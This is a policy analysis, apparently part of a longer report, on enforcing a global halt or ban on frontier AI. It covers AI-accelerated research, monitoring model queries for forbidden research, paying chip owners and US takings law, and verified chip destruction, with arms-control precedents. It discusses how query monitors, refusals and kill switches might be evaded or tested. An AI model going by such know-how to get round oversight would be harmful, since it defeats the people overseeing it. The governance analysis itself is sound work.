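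The companies' own reports are mixed:

- Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report from October, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research. Some parts of the work were becoming automated, but people remained involved.
- By late November, Google DeepMind was crediting recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI, for Gemini's advances. Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement* adds that AI agents already controlled some of the computing resources for developing the next models.
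- OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had an automated "research intern", which could do well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. People still chose the priorities and judged the results.
- In November, OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks related to inference, as Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported.

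METR also studied Anthropic from the inside. It estimated that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI probably caused most of the speedup. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes these findings. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the findings. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but did not see the redacted evidence.

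The assumption from August 2025 is therefore no longer safe for the strongest models. These models do not seem able to replace a research team, but they can make a small one much more productive. The estimate for Anthropic probably overstates what the models could do under a ban, because Anthropic also has many skilled researchers and a huge number of chips. But even a smaller effect could matter over time. Training efficiency normally improves threefold each year. If hidden projects with AI help made only two years' worth of that progress in four years, the computation needed for a given capability would still fall to a ninth.

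The assumption still looks reasonable for many older models. OpenAI's o1, from 2024, was 7% as efficient as the experts in TasteVal. In December 2025, four months after Scher and colleagues made their judgment, the efficiency of the leading models began doubling about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. A ban that began in 2027 would probably have to deal with existing models considerably better at research than Opus 5.5.

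### Controlling what existing models do

Governments could respond by monitoring queries, restricting which models people may run, capping how much they use them, or switching the chips off.

Many AI companies already scan queries for signs of misuse, such as attempts to make biological weapons. Scher and Thiergart suggest that one country could supply a program that checks every query and answer at another country's data centers for forbidden research. They estimate that the program would take one to two years to develop and add less than 10% to the cost of running the models. It would work only if the models' parameters could not leave the monitored site, since anyone with a copy could run the models elsewhere.

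Even if the program recognized only 10% of forbidden queries, a project that made 50 would have about a 0.5% chance of escaping notice. False alarms would be a bigger problem. If a service handled 2 billion queries a day and the program wrongly flagged 0.1% of them, inspectors would have 2 million innocent queries to review daily. They could reduce that number by looking for accounts with many suspicious queries over several weeks.

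The rule would also be hard to write. A request to make a program run faster could come from a hospital or a secret AI project. Scher and Thiergart note that a broad rule against discussing cybersecurity would be easier to enforce than a narrow one against cyberattacks. Likewise, a program could enforce a ban on all machine-learning research more reliably than a ban on research toward superintelligence, but the broader ban would also block much of the narrow AI work the draft allows.

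Restricting the models would avoid some of these judgments. A government could let people freely run models from before December 2025 and allow stronger ones only at monitored sites. On four of the TasteVal problems, Opus 4.5, from late 2025, was only 14% as efficient as the experts. Users would lose the newest models but keep systems that were among the best in the world a year ago.

Developers could also train the stronger models to refuse forbidden research. Two Anthropic models, Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.1, already refused one of the eight TasteVal problems, though not because of a ban. Scher and Thiergart thought making 2024 models refuse reliably would take a few years of substantial effort, and warned that it could be far harder for more advanced models. Anyone who controlled a model's parameters could also train it to stop refusing. Refusals and a list of permitted models would do little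 about powerful models that people had already downloaded and could run on 16 or fewer uninspected H100s.

A cap on use would mainly affect large projects. Udinmwen reports that some AI researchers spend up to $23,000 a day on coding agents. A limit of $100 a day per person would cut that by more than 99% and leave most ordinary users unaffected. It would not stop a small project, because the AI services for one TasteVal attempt cost only about $180, which is within two days' allowance. The provider would have to check customers' identities so that nobody could open hundreds of accounts.

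The last option is to switch the chips off, which the draft already requires when inspectors cannot verify how they are used. This would be the most reliable response, but shutting down all inference would end the services that Scher and colleagues want to preserve. A narrower rule would keep only the strongest models off until monitoring was ready and let older ones keep running.

These restrictions would fit a halt or a permanent ban better than they would fit Plan A's managed slowdown. Plan A would use advanced AI to work on alignment, so it would need to allow AI models to do research under supervision.

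### Keeping users' work private

Inspecting a training run could expose medical records, bank data or trade secrets, because the draft gives the technical body's staff access to all the training data. These inspectors would work under supervision, the site would log what they looked at, and they could not take storage devices away. Scher and Thiergart suggest that inspectors who have seen sensitive code might have to live at the site with limited communication until the secrets were less valuable.

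Monitoring queries would affect far more people, including patients, lawyers and journalists who have nothing to do with AI research. The checking program could limit the harm by telling the foreign government only whether a query was permitted. If the program flagged a query, a small international committee could read it on a computer with no outside connection. Military and intelligence sites could rely more on automated checks and admit foreign inspectors less often.

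Governments have agreed to reveal sensitive technical data before. Under the 1991 START treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to share almost all the data their missiles transmitted during test flights. Query monitoring would need stricter limits because it would involve private conversations rather than weapons data.

Inspectors could check that the program was working, without reading real users' messages, by sending forbidden test queries from ordinary-looking accounts and seeing whether the program flagged them. If an operator had secretly turned it off for 1% of its traffic, there would be about a 95% chance that at least one of 300 randomly placed test queries would fall in that 1%. The operator must not be able to recognize the tests, and inspectors would need to know how the program normally responded to a query to interpret a miss.

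## Paying owners for chips and the law on taking them

Many of these rules would cost owners money, and owners who expect compensation have less reason to hide their chips. Buying every AI chip in the world would cost roughly $700 billion at the prices owners paid. A halt that let the large data centers keep running would cost far less, because governments would mainly have to pay the owners of small clusters.

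### Four ways to pay

Scher and colleagues suggest that governments could buy chips outright, let owners keep chips that they move to a monitored site, offer incentives such as subsidized electricity, and buy broken chips at a reduced price. They rate payment as very useful for bringing in domestic clusters of 16 to 100 H100-equivalents, somewhat useful for clusters of 1,000, and not useful for clusters of 10,000 or more.

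Outright purchase would appeal most to owners whose chips earn little, such as a broker with unsold stock or a startup that has closed. A cloud company that rents out H100s for $24,000 a year each would want a much higher price.

A university that still needs its chips would probably prefer help moving them. The 200 H100s in the earlier example need about 325 kilowatts. If space in a commercial data center rents for $180 per kilowatt a month, close to recent US averages, housing the chips would cost about $700,000 a year, compared with about $5 million to buy them. For a million H100s, the government would pay $3.5 billion a year in rent or $26 billion to buy them. Renting space would be cheaper for about seven years, longer than most of the chips will last.

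Free electricity is a weaker incentive. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, an H100 and its cooling use about $1,400 of electricity a year, a small fraction of what the chip can earn. The offer would matter more to owners of older chips, which use more power for the same amount of computing.

The reduced price for broken chips is meant to stop anyone from repairing them and using them in secret. Data centers with failed boards would probably accept it, but repair shops might not sell. If the government paid $2,000 for a dead H100 and a working one sold for $25,000, a shop that could fix it for $5,000 would make more money by fixing it. But if the price for dead chips were close to the price for working ones, owners would have no reason to keep their chips in good condition before selling them.

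### What the world stock would cost

Nvidia's accounts are the best starting point. Nvidia (2025) reported data-center revenue of $115.2 billion for the year to January 2025, up 142%, which implies about $47.6 billion the year before. Nvidia (2026) reported $193.7 billion for the following year. In the current fiscal year, Nvidia reported $75.2 billion for the first quarter, $89.0 billion for the second (Nvidia, *Quarterly Results*, 2026) and $107.6 billion for the third, which ended on 25 October.

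The table also shows the estimated current value of those purchases. Large technology companies typically spread the cost of servers over five or six years. The calculation uses five years of equal annual depreciation and dates each purchase to the middle of its period.

| Period | Data-center revenue | Share of value left | Value left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year to January 2024 | $48 billion | 35% | $17 billion |
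| Year to January 2025 | $115 billion | 55% | $63 billion |
| Year to January 2026 | $194 billion | 75% | $145 billion |
| Quarter to April 2026 | $75 billion | 88% | $66 billion |
| Quarter to July 2026 | $89 billion | 93% | $82 billion |
| Quarter to October 2026 | $108 billion | 98% | $105 billion |
| Total | $628 billion | 76% | $478 billion |

Some of this revenue came from cables and switches. Epoch AI puts the computing share at 80–85%, which leaves about $520 billion for Nvidia's chips. Other makers supplied about a third of the world's AI computing power. At Nvidia's prices, their chips would add about $255 billion, bringing the total to about $775 billion. Google and Amazon probably pay much less for chips they design themselves, because they avoid Nvidia's gross margin of about 75%. If the other makers' chips cost half as much for the same computing power, the total would be about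 $650 billion. For a stock of 40 million H100-equivalents, a middle figure of $700 billion comes to $17,500 each.

This covers only the chips. Epoch AI points out that chip prices exclude much of the cost of servers, clusters and buildings. Nvidia's networking equipment alone would add about $110 billion.

### How the choice of price changes the bill

| Basis for payment | Per H100-equivalent | World total |
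|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | $17,500 | $700 billion |
| Purchase price less five-year depreciation | $13,300 | $530 billion |
| Purchase price less three-year depreciation | $10,700 | $430 billion |
| Market price before the ban | $15,000–$26,000 | $600 billion–$1 trillion |
| Market price after a ban that halves it | $7,500–$13,000 | $300–$520 billion |
| Scrap value after a ban on all use | $100 | $4 billion |

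The market prices before the ban range from about half an H100's launch price to the price on Stoa in August. These prices could exceed what owners paid because chips are scarce. The last two rows are illustrations, since nobody knows what chips would sell for after a ban. If owners could still run existing models and factories stopped making new chips, prices might rise.

Under a halt like the one Scher and colleagues propose, governments would not have to buy every chip. But a permanent ban that ended in destroying the chips would raise the question of whether to pay owners for all of them. About 72% of the stock is in the United States, so paying for the American share at purchase price would cost around $500 billion, more than half of a year's US military spending.

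### Chips pledged for loans

Some chips are collateral for loans, so lenders can seize them if the borrower does not repay. Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026) reported that the cloud company CoreWeave had borrowed the money against chips and a customer contract. The law firm Latham & Watkins (2026) describes the loan as the first GPU-backed financing with an investment-grade rating. CoreWeave followed it with a $3.1 billion loan in May, which Latham & Watkins says investors can trade, and a $2.6 billion loan in August.

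The investment firm Wing VC counts more than $20 billion of announced GPU-backed loans. That is only about 3% of what the world's chips cost, but companies have also borrowed against their general credit to buy chips. SemiAnalysis forecasts that the need for AI debt will soon exceed the size of all other US asset-backed markets.

Falling chip prices are already lenders' biggest concern, according to the financial news service 9fin, which says this is why the borrower has to repay the whole loan in installments. Lenders also rely heavily on the customer renting the chips. According to Wing VC's *How the GPU Became Collateral* (2026), CoreWeave pays 2.25 percentage points above a benchmark rate when a hyperscaler has agreed to rent the chips, and 4.5 to 5.5 points above it with weaker customers, for broadly the same hardware. A ban might therefore do lenders little harm if the customer could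 keep using the chips, but a ban on all use could make both the chips and the rental contract worthless.

The $8.5 billion loan runs until March 2032, according to Converge Digest. Suppose it paid for chips costing $10 billion and CoreWeave repays it in equal amounts over six years. After two years, CoreWeave would owe $5.7 billion. If the government then bought the chips for their purchase price less two years of depreciation on a five-year schedule, it would pay $6 billion, enough to repay the lenders. If it paid half that amount, the lenders would lose $2.7 billion and CoreWeave would get nothing.

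US law protects lenders as well as owners. In *Armstrong v. United States* (1960), the Supreme Court held that the government owed compensation to suppliers whose claims on the materials in unfinished boats became unenforceable when it took the boats. A buyback should therefore pay the lender first. US lenders usually record their claims in public state registers, which inspectors could also search for undeclared chips.

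### When US law requires compensation

The Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Scher and colleagues note that the United States could use its power to take property to centralize chips. If the government took possession of the chips, it would almost certainly have to pay for them. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court held that making growers hand over part of their raisin crop was a taking, and that the compensation requirement covers movable goods as well as land.

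A rule that leaves the chips with their owner but forbids some uses is harder to classify. In *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887), a state ban on making alcohol had cut the value of a brewer's $10,000 brewery to no more than $2,500. The Court said the state owed him nothing, because a state may forbid uses it considers harmful to public health or safety. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Court let Virginia cut down healthy-looking cedar trees without paying for them, because they carried a fungus that killed apple trees.

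*Pennsylvania Coal v. Mahon* (1922) established that regulation becomes a taking if it goes "too far". Since *Penn Central v. New York City* (1978), courts have usually decided whether a rule does so by weighing how much the owner loses, whether the rule upsets the expectations behind the investment, and what kind of government action is involved.

Land gets a stricter test under *Lucas v. South Carolina Coastal Council* (1992), which held that a rule removing all of the land's economic value is a taking unless existing law already barred the use. The Court added that owners of movable property should expect that new rules might make it worthless, at least if its only economic use is sale or manufacture for sale. Owners of AI chips can also make money by running them, so it is unclear whether the remark covers chips.

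Two other cases involved restrictions similar to a halt. In 1942, the US government ordered gold mines to close to free miners and equipment for more urgent war work. In *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958), the Court held that this was not a taking, partly because the government never took possession of the mines. *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002) held that a 32-month freeze on building around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. But a freeze that long would use up about half or more of the working life of a chip that lasts three to six years, whereas land can still be built on afterward.

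| Measure | Closest cases | Would the government have to pay? |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on large training runs | *Mugler*, *Penn Central* | Probably not, if other uses remain |
| Moving chips while owners keep title and access | *Penn Central* | Uncertain |
| Short shutdown | *Central Eureka*, *Tahoe-Sierra* | Probably not |
| Shutdown lasting years | *Penn Central*, *Lucas* | Uncertain |
| Handing chips to the state | *Horne* | Almost certainly |
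| Destroying chips | *Miller v. Schoene*, *Horne* | Uncertain, but more likely than not |

The government would argue that it was preventing a catastrophe. Owners could reply that a chip, unlike an infected tree, does no harm by existing, and that monitoring would be enough. That reply seems much stronger against an order to destroy chips than against a limit on training.

Bump stocks are a recent precedent for destruction without payment. A federal rule that took effect in 2019 made owners destroy or surrender these devices, which let a rifle fire almost like a machine gun. An appeals court rejected a claim for compensation because the law already banned machine guns when people bought their bump stocks. The Supreme Court later struck down the rule for other reasons. Owners of AI chips would have a better claim, since no law forbade the chips when they bought them.

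If compensation is due, courts normally award the market price at the time of the taking but not lost profits. Since *United States v. Miller* (1943), they have generally ignored price changes caused by the government's own project. But in *United States v. Commodities Trading Corp.* (1950), which concerned pepper requisitioned during the Second World War, the Supreme Court held that the government owed the owner only the legal ceiling price. A government might therefore try to save money by restricting chips first and buying them later. The owners would argue that both steps were part of one project, which would entitle them to the price before the ban.

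### China and the European Union

China's constitution allows the state to take private property in the public interest if it pays compensation, and the civil code calls for payment that is "fair and reasonable". Chinese courts are not independent of the Communist Party, so the government would have much more control over the price. It also directly controls some large chip owners, including the state telecommunications companies.

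The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires fair and timely compensation when someone loses property, and separately allows laws to regulate how people use property. In *Booker Aquaculture* (2003), the EU's Court of Justice held that governments could order fish farms to destroy diseased stock without paying for it. Chip owners could argue, as they could in the United States, that their case is different because chips don't carry disease.

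### What earlier buybacks achieved

| Program | What the government obtained | Payments | Share of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, 1996–97 | About 640,000 guns | More than A$300 million | About a fifth to well over half |
| New Zealand, 2019 | About 61,000 guns collected or modified | About NZ$120 million | A quarter to nearly all |
| US purchase of Soviet weapons uranium, 1993–2013 | 500 tonnes | About $17 billion | All of the agreed amount |

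Australia banned most semi-automatic rifles and shotguns after a gunman killed 35 people at Port Arthur. It bought the guns back from their owners and paid for this with a temporary rise in a health-insurance tax. Estimates of compliance vary widely because several states had never required owners to register these guns, so nobody knew how many there were.

New Zealand bought back newly banned guns after the Christchurch mosque attacks without knowing how many there were. Estimates ran from 55,000 to 240,000. The lowest estimate was too low, since owners handed in or modified more guns than that. Payments ranged from 25% of a set price for a gun in poor condition to 95% for one that was nearly new. A chip buyback could use a similar scale. Administration cost about NZ$35 million, nearly double the original estimate.

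The uranium purchase was a contract between two governments. Russia diluted uranium from about 20,000 warheads until it was suitable only for reactors, and an American company bought it and resold it to power plants. For years the fuel generated about a tenth of US electricity. Disputes over price interrupted deliveries in the 1990s, but Russia delivered the full amount. American monitors could check the dilution at Russian plants.

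A similar deal for chips would be harder to pay for, because nobody can modify a chip, the way uranium can be diluted, to run old models but not train new ones. The buyer would have to guard the chips or destroy them, and could recover the money only by renting them out for permitted work. Buying the 7 million or so H100-equivalents outside the United States and China would cost about $120 billion at purchase price, seven times the cost of the uranium.

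### How chips differ from guns

Most gun owners do not earn money from their guns, so a fair price may be enough to persuade them. A chip's owner will compare the offer with the income that the ban still allows, so the terms of the ban would matter as much as the price. Few owners would accept $25,000 for an H100 that could earn $15,000 a year after costs for three more years, but the same offer would look generous if the ban cut that income to $5,000 a year.

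Large owners are also much easier to find, and five American companies own most of the capacity. Buyers that Nvidia classes as hyperscale accounted for $60.1 billion of its $107.6 billion in data-center revenue last quarter, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). A government could negotiate with each of these companies individually, and their executives would risk prosecution if they hid chips. But with hundreds of billions of dollars at stake, the companies could afford years of lawsuits and lobbying. An open offer like the gun buybacks would suit the thousands of smaller owners better.

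### Overpaying and paying for replacements

If the government paid the same price for every chip, owners would sell it their oldest ones. At $10,000 for any data-center chip, they would hand over V100s that sell for a few hundred dollars and keep their B200s. Paying by speed would reduce the problem. At $15,000 per H100-equivalent, the government would pay about $1,900 for a V100, about $4,700 for an A100 and about $34,000 for a B200. The V100 payment would still be too high, and the B200 payment would be about $10,000 below Stoa's price, so the government would need a separate price for each model.

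Overpaying somewhat for old chips might be worthwhile. At $1,900 each, the 127 V100s that make up a covered cluster would cost about $240,000. That could be cheaper than searching for them, especially if the owner had never declared them.

A buyback could also pay for new chips. An owner who sold 1,000 H100s at $25,860 each could buy about 590 B200s at Stoa's price, which together would have a third more computing power than the chips sold. A guaranteed price anywhere near the market price would also make it profitable for manufacturers to build chips just to sell them to the government, since Nvidia's production costs, for example, are about a quarter of its revenue.

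Governments could prevent most of this by paying only for chips sold before a reference date and by controlling new production. Scher and colleagues' draft would allow a cap on annual output, which would leave room to replace aging chips. The sale contract could also bar the seller from buying replacements without approval.

Smuggled chips sell for far more in China than in the United States, so an offer to buy them at the American price would attract almost none of them. Offering everyone the Chinese price would encourage more smuggling into China. The Chinese government could limit the higher price to chips whose holders could prove they were already in the country on the reference date.

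## Switching off and destroying chips, with proof

A government that buys chips, or orders their owners to stop using them, must also convince other governments that the chips no longer work. It can cut the power, which an owner could restore within hours, or destroy the processors permanently by shredding them. Scher and colleagues' draft uses both methods and several in between, although it is designed for a halt rather than a ban and would let most chips keep running.

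### Steps from a power cut to destruction

The times in the table are rough estimates for a site with 10,000 H100s.

| Step | What inspectors must see | Time to reverse |
|---|---|---|
| Cut the power and seal the switches | Intact seals, no current in any supply cable, no connected generator | Hours to a few days |
| Remove the network equipment | Empty racks, and every listed part in a guarded store | Days with spare parts, months without |
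| Remove the processors | Empty sockets, and every processor in a guarded store | One to several weeks |
| Disable the processors permanently | Each processor failing a test that it passed before | Perhaps never, or hours if the method has a flaw |
| Destroy the processors | The identity check, the shredding and the residue | Never, so the owner needs new chips |

A power cut is easy to check when it covers a whole site, but harder when it covers only one hall. On a site that draws 100 megawatts, a meter with a 0.5% error could miss 500 kilowatts, enough to run about 500 H100s. Those chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a little over three weeks, so inspectors would need a meter on each hall's supply. The draft requires inspectors to verify continuously that the chips stay off, either in person or with approved equipment.

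If a site's power were cut, other governments would have little warning if the owner broke the seals and restarted it. Once running again, a site with 100,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in under three hours. Removing the network equipment would stop the servers from working together, but each eight-chip server would still run, and spare network switches are easy to buy.

Removing the processors would delay a restart for longer. If a technician needed an hour to refit each of the 1,250 servers at a site with 10,000 H100s, 20 technicians would need about eight working days, plus the time to get the processors back. The delay would be longest if the processors were stored abroad. Scher and colleagues mention putting important AI infrastructure in third countries, which could confiscate or destroy it if its owner's government left the agreement.

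### Disabling chips electronically

Many processors contain tiny fuses that a manufacturer can blow to permanently fix a setting. A future AI chip could have a fuse that shuts down its arithmetic circuits. Nvidia says its current chips have no kill switches, so inspectors would have to disable them by hand, for example with excess voltage. They would then have to show that the processor itself had failed, not just a cheap part on the board.

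Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include kill switches. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would let the agreement's executive council remotely disable chips whose use inspectors could not verify, but the United States and China could each veto the shutdown of its own chips. Scher and colleagues also describe a version without this weakness, in which each country could permanently shut off the other's clusters, but their draft does not adopt it. Both countries' militaries would probably worry about a hacker or a nervous rival using the switch.

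An owner might also block a shutdown signal by disconnecting the chips. Another of Scher and colleagues' options avoids this problem by making new chips stop working unless several countries keep renewing the chips' licenses. The license period would have to be short, because even with weekly renewal, a cluster of about 1,700 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP before its license expired.

Scher and Thiergart discuss enclosures that destroy a chip if anyone opens them, which would make a lock harder to remove. They expect the enclosures to take one to five years to develop. Until then, a government that wants chips disabled for good has to destroy them.

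### Processors, memory, boards and network equipment

An AI chip as sold is an assembly of parts, and some of them remain useful after the others have failed.

| Part | Risk if it survives | Suitable treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Processor | A repair shop could mount it on another board | Check its identity, then shred it |
| Memory stacks | A secret factory could use them in new chips | Shred them finely |
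| Circuit board | It could carry a hidden processor, or lend one its serial number | Shred it with the processor |
| Switches made for AI chips | They could join hidden processors into a fast cluster | Destroy them or store them under seal |
| Ordinary network equipment | Little, since any data center can buy it | Record it and allow approved resale |

The memory needs the finest shredding. Each stack in an H100 is about 11 millimeters across, so a machine that cuts hard disks into 20-millimeter pieces could let one through whole. The US National Security Agency requires solid-state drives, which also store data in small chips, to be reduced to pieces no larger than 2 millimeters. That would be a sensible standard for AI chips too.

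### Broken chips, certificates and salvage

Under the draft, a broken chip counts as working until inspectors certify its destruction. Otherwise an owner could report chips as broken, repair them and build a hidden cluster. At the GPU failure rate that Meta reported, a site with 100,000 chips would have about 6,200 failures a year. If the owner could write those chips off without an inspection and have one in 20 repaired, it would gain about 310 unrecorded chips a year.

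Scher and colleagues' draft has four rules on destruction:

- Nobody may destroy an AI chip without oversight.
- The method must be one that the technical body has approved.
- The country must send the technical body a certificate for what it destroyed.
- Nobody may salvage or resell components without express permission.

The draft leaves the details to an annex. A useful certificate would give the chip's model and identity, the date, place and method of destruction, and the signatures of inspectors from at least two countries. The rule against salvaging parts would end a legitimate repair trade, but without it an owner could remove the processor and memory from a board and destroy only the rest.

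A country that leaves the agreement must give 12 months' notice. During that time, it must either transfer its covered clusters and advanced chip-making equipment to a site the council approves or make them permanently inoperable.

### A destruction line, step by step

Data centers already destroy hardware in large numbers, mainly to protect the data on old disks. Staff scan each disk's serial number and shred the disk, and the contractor issues a certificate of destruction. The customer normally wants the disk destroyed, so the process guards against carelessness and theft. A process for destroying AI chips would also have to guard against customers who want to keep them.

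It could work like this:

1. Inspectors compare the seals on each crate with the custody record and count the servers.
2. They check the serial numbers against the register, switch on each server and run a short test that only the declared model could pass. Chips with a cryptographic identity must also prove it.
3. They take the cooler off any chip that does not start, read the markings on the processor and compare an X-ray with one of a genuine chip.
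4. Staff take the modules out of the servers and carry them to the shredder in full view of cameras and inspectors from both sides.
5. The shredder cuts the modules into coarse pieces, and a second machine grinds these to 2 millimeters.
6. Inspectors sieve the residue, examine samples under a microscope and keep it under seal until the day's records agree.
7. Both sides sign the certificates, and the technical body marks the chips as destroyed in the register. It should keep the entries, so that an inspector who later finds one of those numbers on a working chip will know that somebody cheated.

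The main fraud to catch is substitution, in which an owner shreds a fake, dead or cheaper chip in place of a working one. Shredding destroys the evidence, and weighing the residue would not reveal the swap, because the processor in an H100 contains at most about 1.5 grams of silicon, while the card version of the H100 weighs about 1.2 kilograms. Inspectors therefore have to detect a substitute before it reaches the shredder.

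Prosecutors say that smugglers have already used this trick on inspectors. In *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the US Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York alleges that the defendants in the Supermicro case set out thousands of non-working replica servers in a rented warehouse after the real ones had gone to China. Before a visit by the US Commerce Department, surveillance cameras recorded two men using a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas.

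Supermicro's compliance team had earlier counted 2,107 servers, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China*. If each real server had eight chips, a destruction line that checked only the stickers would have certified nearly 17,000 working chips as destroyed. One of the men, a broker, agreed in November 2026 to plead guilty to four counts. A Supermicro co-founder has pleaded not guilty.

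The replicas would have failed the test in step 2 as soon as somebody tried to switch them on. Dead chips are a better disguise because inspectors can't use a test or a cryptographic challenge to identify them. An owner could buy dead H100s from repair shops, relabel them with the serial numbers of working ones and report a batch of failures. Inspectors should be suspicious of any site whose chips fail much more often than similar chips elsewhere.

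### How many chips a line could destroy

Truck-mounted shredders can destroy several hundred disks an hour, so the inspectors would probably be slower than the machines. If they needed a minute to watch each chip module go in, a line running two eight-hour shifts would destroy 960 chips a day, or about 290,000 in 300 working days. If testing a server took half an hour, four test benches could keep up with the line.

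Nobody has an exact count of physical AI chips. If there are 20 million, 70 lines could destroy them all in a year. With six inspectors per line on each shift, that would take about 840 inspectors, not counting cover for leave. The waste would be about 24,000 tonnes, compared with the 62 million tonnes of electronics the world threw away in 2022.

Even a halt that kept the chips running would need some lines to destroy faulty ones. At the failure rate above, about 3,400 of 20 million chips would fail each day, enough to occupy four or five lines if none could be repaired. If China left the agreement and chose to destroy its chips, it would have 12 months to do so. The 1.12 million H100-equivalents that its companies officially owned at the end of 2025 would need about four lines if each were a single chip, and more if many were slower chips. Capacity seems unlikely to be the main obstacle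 in any of these cases if governments train the inspectors in advance.

### Warships under the Washington Treaty

In 1922, five naval powers agreed to limit their fleets of battleships and battlecruisers. Their treaty, which Britain printed as *Treaty Between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (1924), lists by name 45 existing American, British and Japanese ships for early disposal, along with others still under construction.

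Within six months of the treaty taking effect, each navy had to make the ships unfit for war by removing or destroying their guns, ammunition, aiming equipment and radios, and either their main engines or their armor. Within 18 months, it had to sink the ships, break them up or turn them into practice targets. A chip agreement could copy this two-stage approach by having owners remove processors quickly and destroy them later.

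The treaty took effect only in August 1923, a year and a half after the signing, because governments were slow to ratify it. By March 1923, the United States had already stopped work on 11 ships, sold two battleships for breaking up and dismantled five more, according to Hansard (1923), the record of debates in the British Parliament. The First Lord of the Admiralty reported in Hansard (1926) that Britain had scrapped 20 ships and converted another into living quarters.

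Scrapping also saved money. Britain canceled four planned ships that would have cost £30 million and lost only about £2 million on them. Each ship in reserve had cost about £100,000 a year to maintain, and none of the British ships was in full service during the talks. The seven American battleships were all obsolete. Owners of AI chips would give up equipment that still earns money, so governments should expect more resistance.

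The treaty had no inspectors, but battleships are hard to hide. The treaty's main weakness was an exception that let each country convert two condemned hulls into aircraft carriers to save money. Japan's two conversions, *Akagi* and *Kaga*, took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941. The draft's ban on salvage without permission would guard against this kind of reuse.

### Missiles and bombers under START

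The 1991 START treaty took effect in December 1994, delayed largely by the collapse of the Soviet Union. It gave the parties seven years to make their cuts, and they met the deadline. Between 1990 and 2001, American and former Soviet forces fell from about 4,700 deployed missiles and bombers to about 2,400.

The treaty specified how to destroy each type of equipment. The United States cut up about 365 B-52 bombers at a base in Arizona, many of them with a 13,000-pound guillotine, and left the pieces in the open for 90 days so that satellites could photograph them. Crews blew up or dug out missile silos and left them exposed too. Satellites could not confirm that an AI chip had been destroyed, so inspectors would have to be present.

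START let countries keep their warheads, and the United States turned some of its old missiles into space rockets. The equivalent for chips would be to shred the servers and keep the processors.

The United States paid for much of the work in the former Soviet republics, and some of the money was wasted. It spent about $100 million on a Russian plant for disposing of missile fuel, then learned that Russia had already used the fuel for space launches. Neither country is known to have hidden a large stock of missiles from the other.

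### Chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. Eight countries declared a total of about 72,000 tonnes of chemical agents, and international inspectors monitored their destruction. The convention allowed ten years to finish, with extensions to 2012 at the latest. Russia finished in 2017 and the United States in 2023. In the 1980s, the US Army had expected its program to cost less than $2 billion, but it ended up costing about $40 billion.

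Most of the delay and expense came from building plants that could destroy nerve and mustard agents without poisoning workers and neighbors. Shredding chips produces metal dust but nothing nearly as dangerous, so the cost of destroying chemical weapons is a poor guide to the cost of destroying chips. The inspectors' experience with false declarations is more relevant.

Libya declared its chemical weapons in 2004 but left out several hundred shells filled with mustard agent, which were discovered after its government fell in 2011. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes in 2013. Inspectors correctly certified that all of it had been destroyed, but their certificates covered only what Syria had chosen to declare. Syrian forces used sarin, a nerve agent, in 2017. After the Syrian government fell in December 2024, the inspecting organization said that more than 100 undeclared sites might have been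 involved in the chemical weapons program.

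## How the stock changes over time under a ban

Chips that inspectors never find leave the stock only when they break, and probably fewer than a tenth of working AI chips break for good each year. Developers have been cutting the computation needed to train an equally capable model by about two-thirds each year. Unless a ban slowed that research almost to a stop, a hidden stock of chips would become more dangerous over time.

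### How long AI chips last

Reports of chip failures often don't distinguish chips that have died from chips that need only a repair or a restart. The most detailed public figures come from Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run on 16,384 H100s. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) counts 419 hardware failures in that run, or one per 50,000 GPU-hours, but Meta's own breakdown of the 419 includes 54 software bugs and 35 faults in network switches and cables.

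| What counts as a failure | Number in 54 days | Yearly rate per GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Any unexpected interruption | 419 | 17% |
| Faulty GPU or faulty GPU memory | 220 | 9% |
| Faulty GPU only | 148 | 6% |

The calculations below use 9%. That is probably too high for permanent failures among new chips, because Meta counted interruptions and did not say how many of the GPUs were beyond repair. Parshall's estimate of one technician visit a year for every 16 chips comes to 6% per chip.

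More recent data also cover errors rather than permanent failures. In 2025, researchers at the University of Illinois published two and a half years of error records for 1,056 A100s and H100s in the Delta supercomputer. The average H100 had memory errors about three times as often as the average A100, though its other critical parts were more reliable. A GPU can usually recover from a memory error after a reset, so error counts are a poor guide to how many chips will fail permanently.

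Owners often retire working chips because newer ones do more computation with the same electricity. This is partly why the usual estimates of a chip's life are three to six years. In late 2025, a Google executive said the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were still fully in use. At a failure rate of 9% a year, 47% of chips would still work after eight years. If a ban cut off the supply of faster chips, owners would have little reason to retire working ones, and failure would become the main limit on how long chips last.

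Failures could become more common as chips age. H100s have been on sale only since late 2022, so nobody knows how many will fail in their eighth year. The owner of a hidden cluster might also lose more chips than Meta did, because it could not send broken ones back to the manufacturer. But it could run its chips more gently or keep some switched off as spares.

### Replacing worn-out chips

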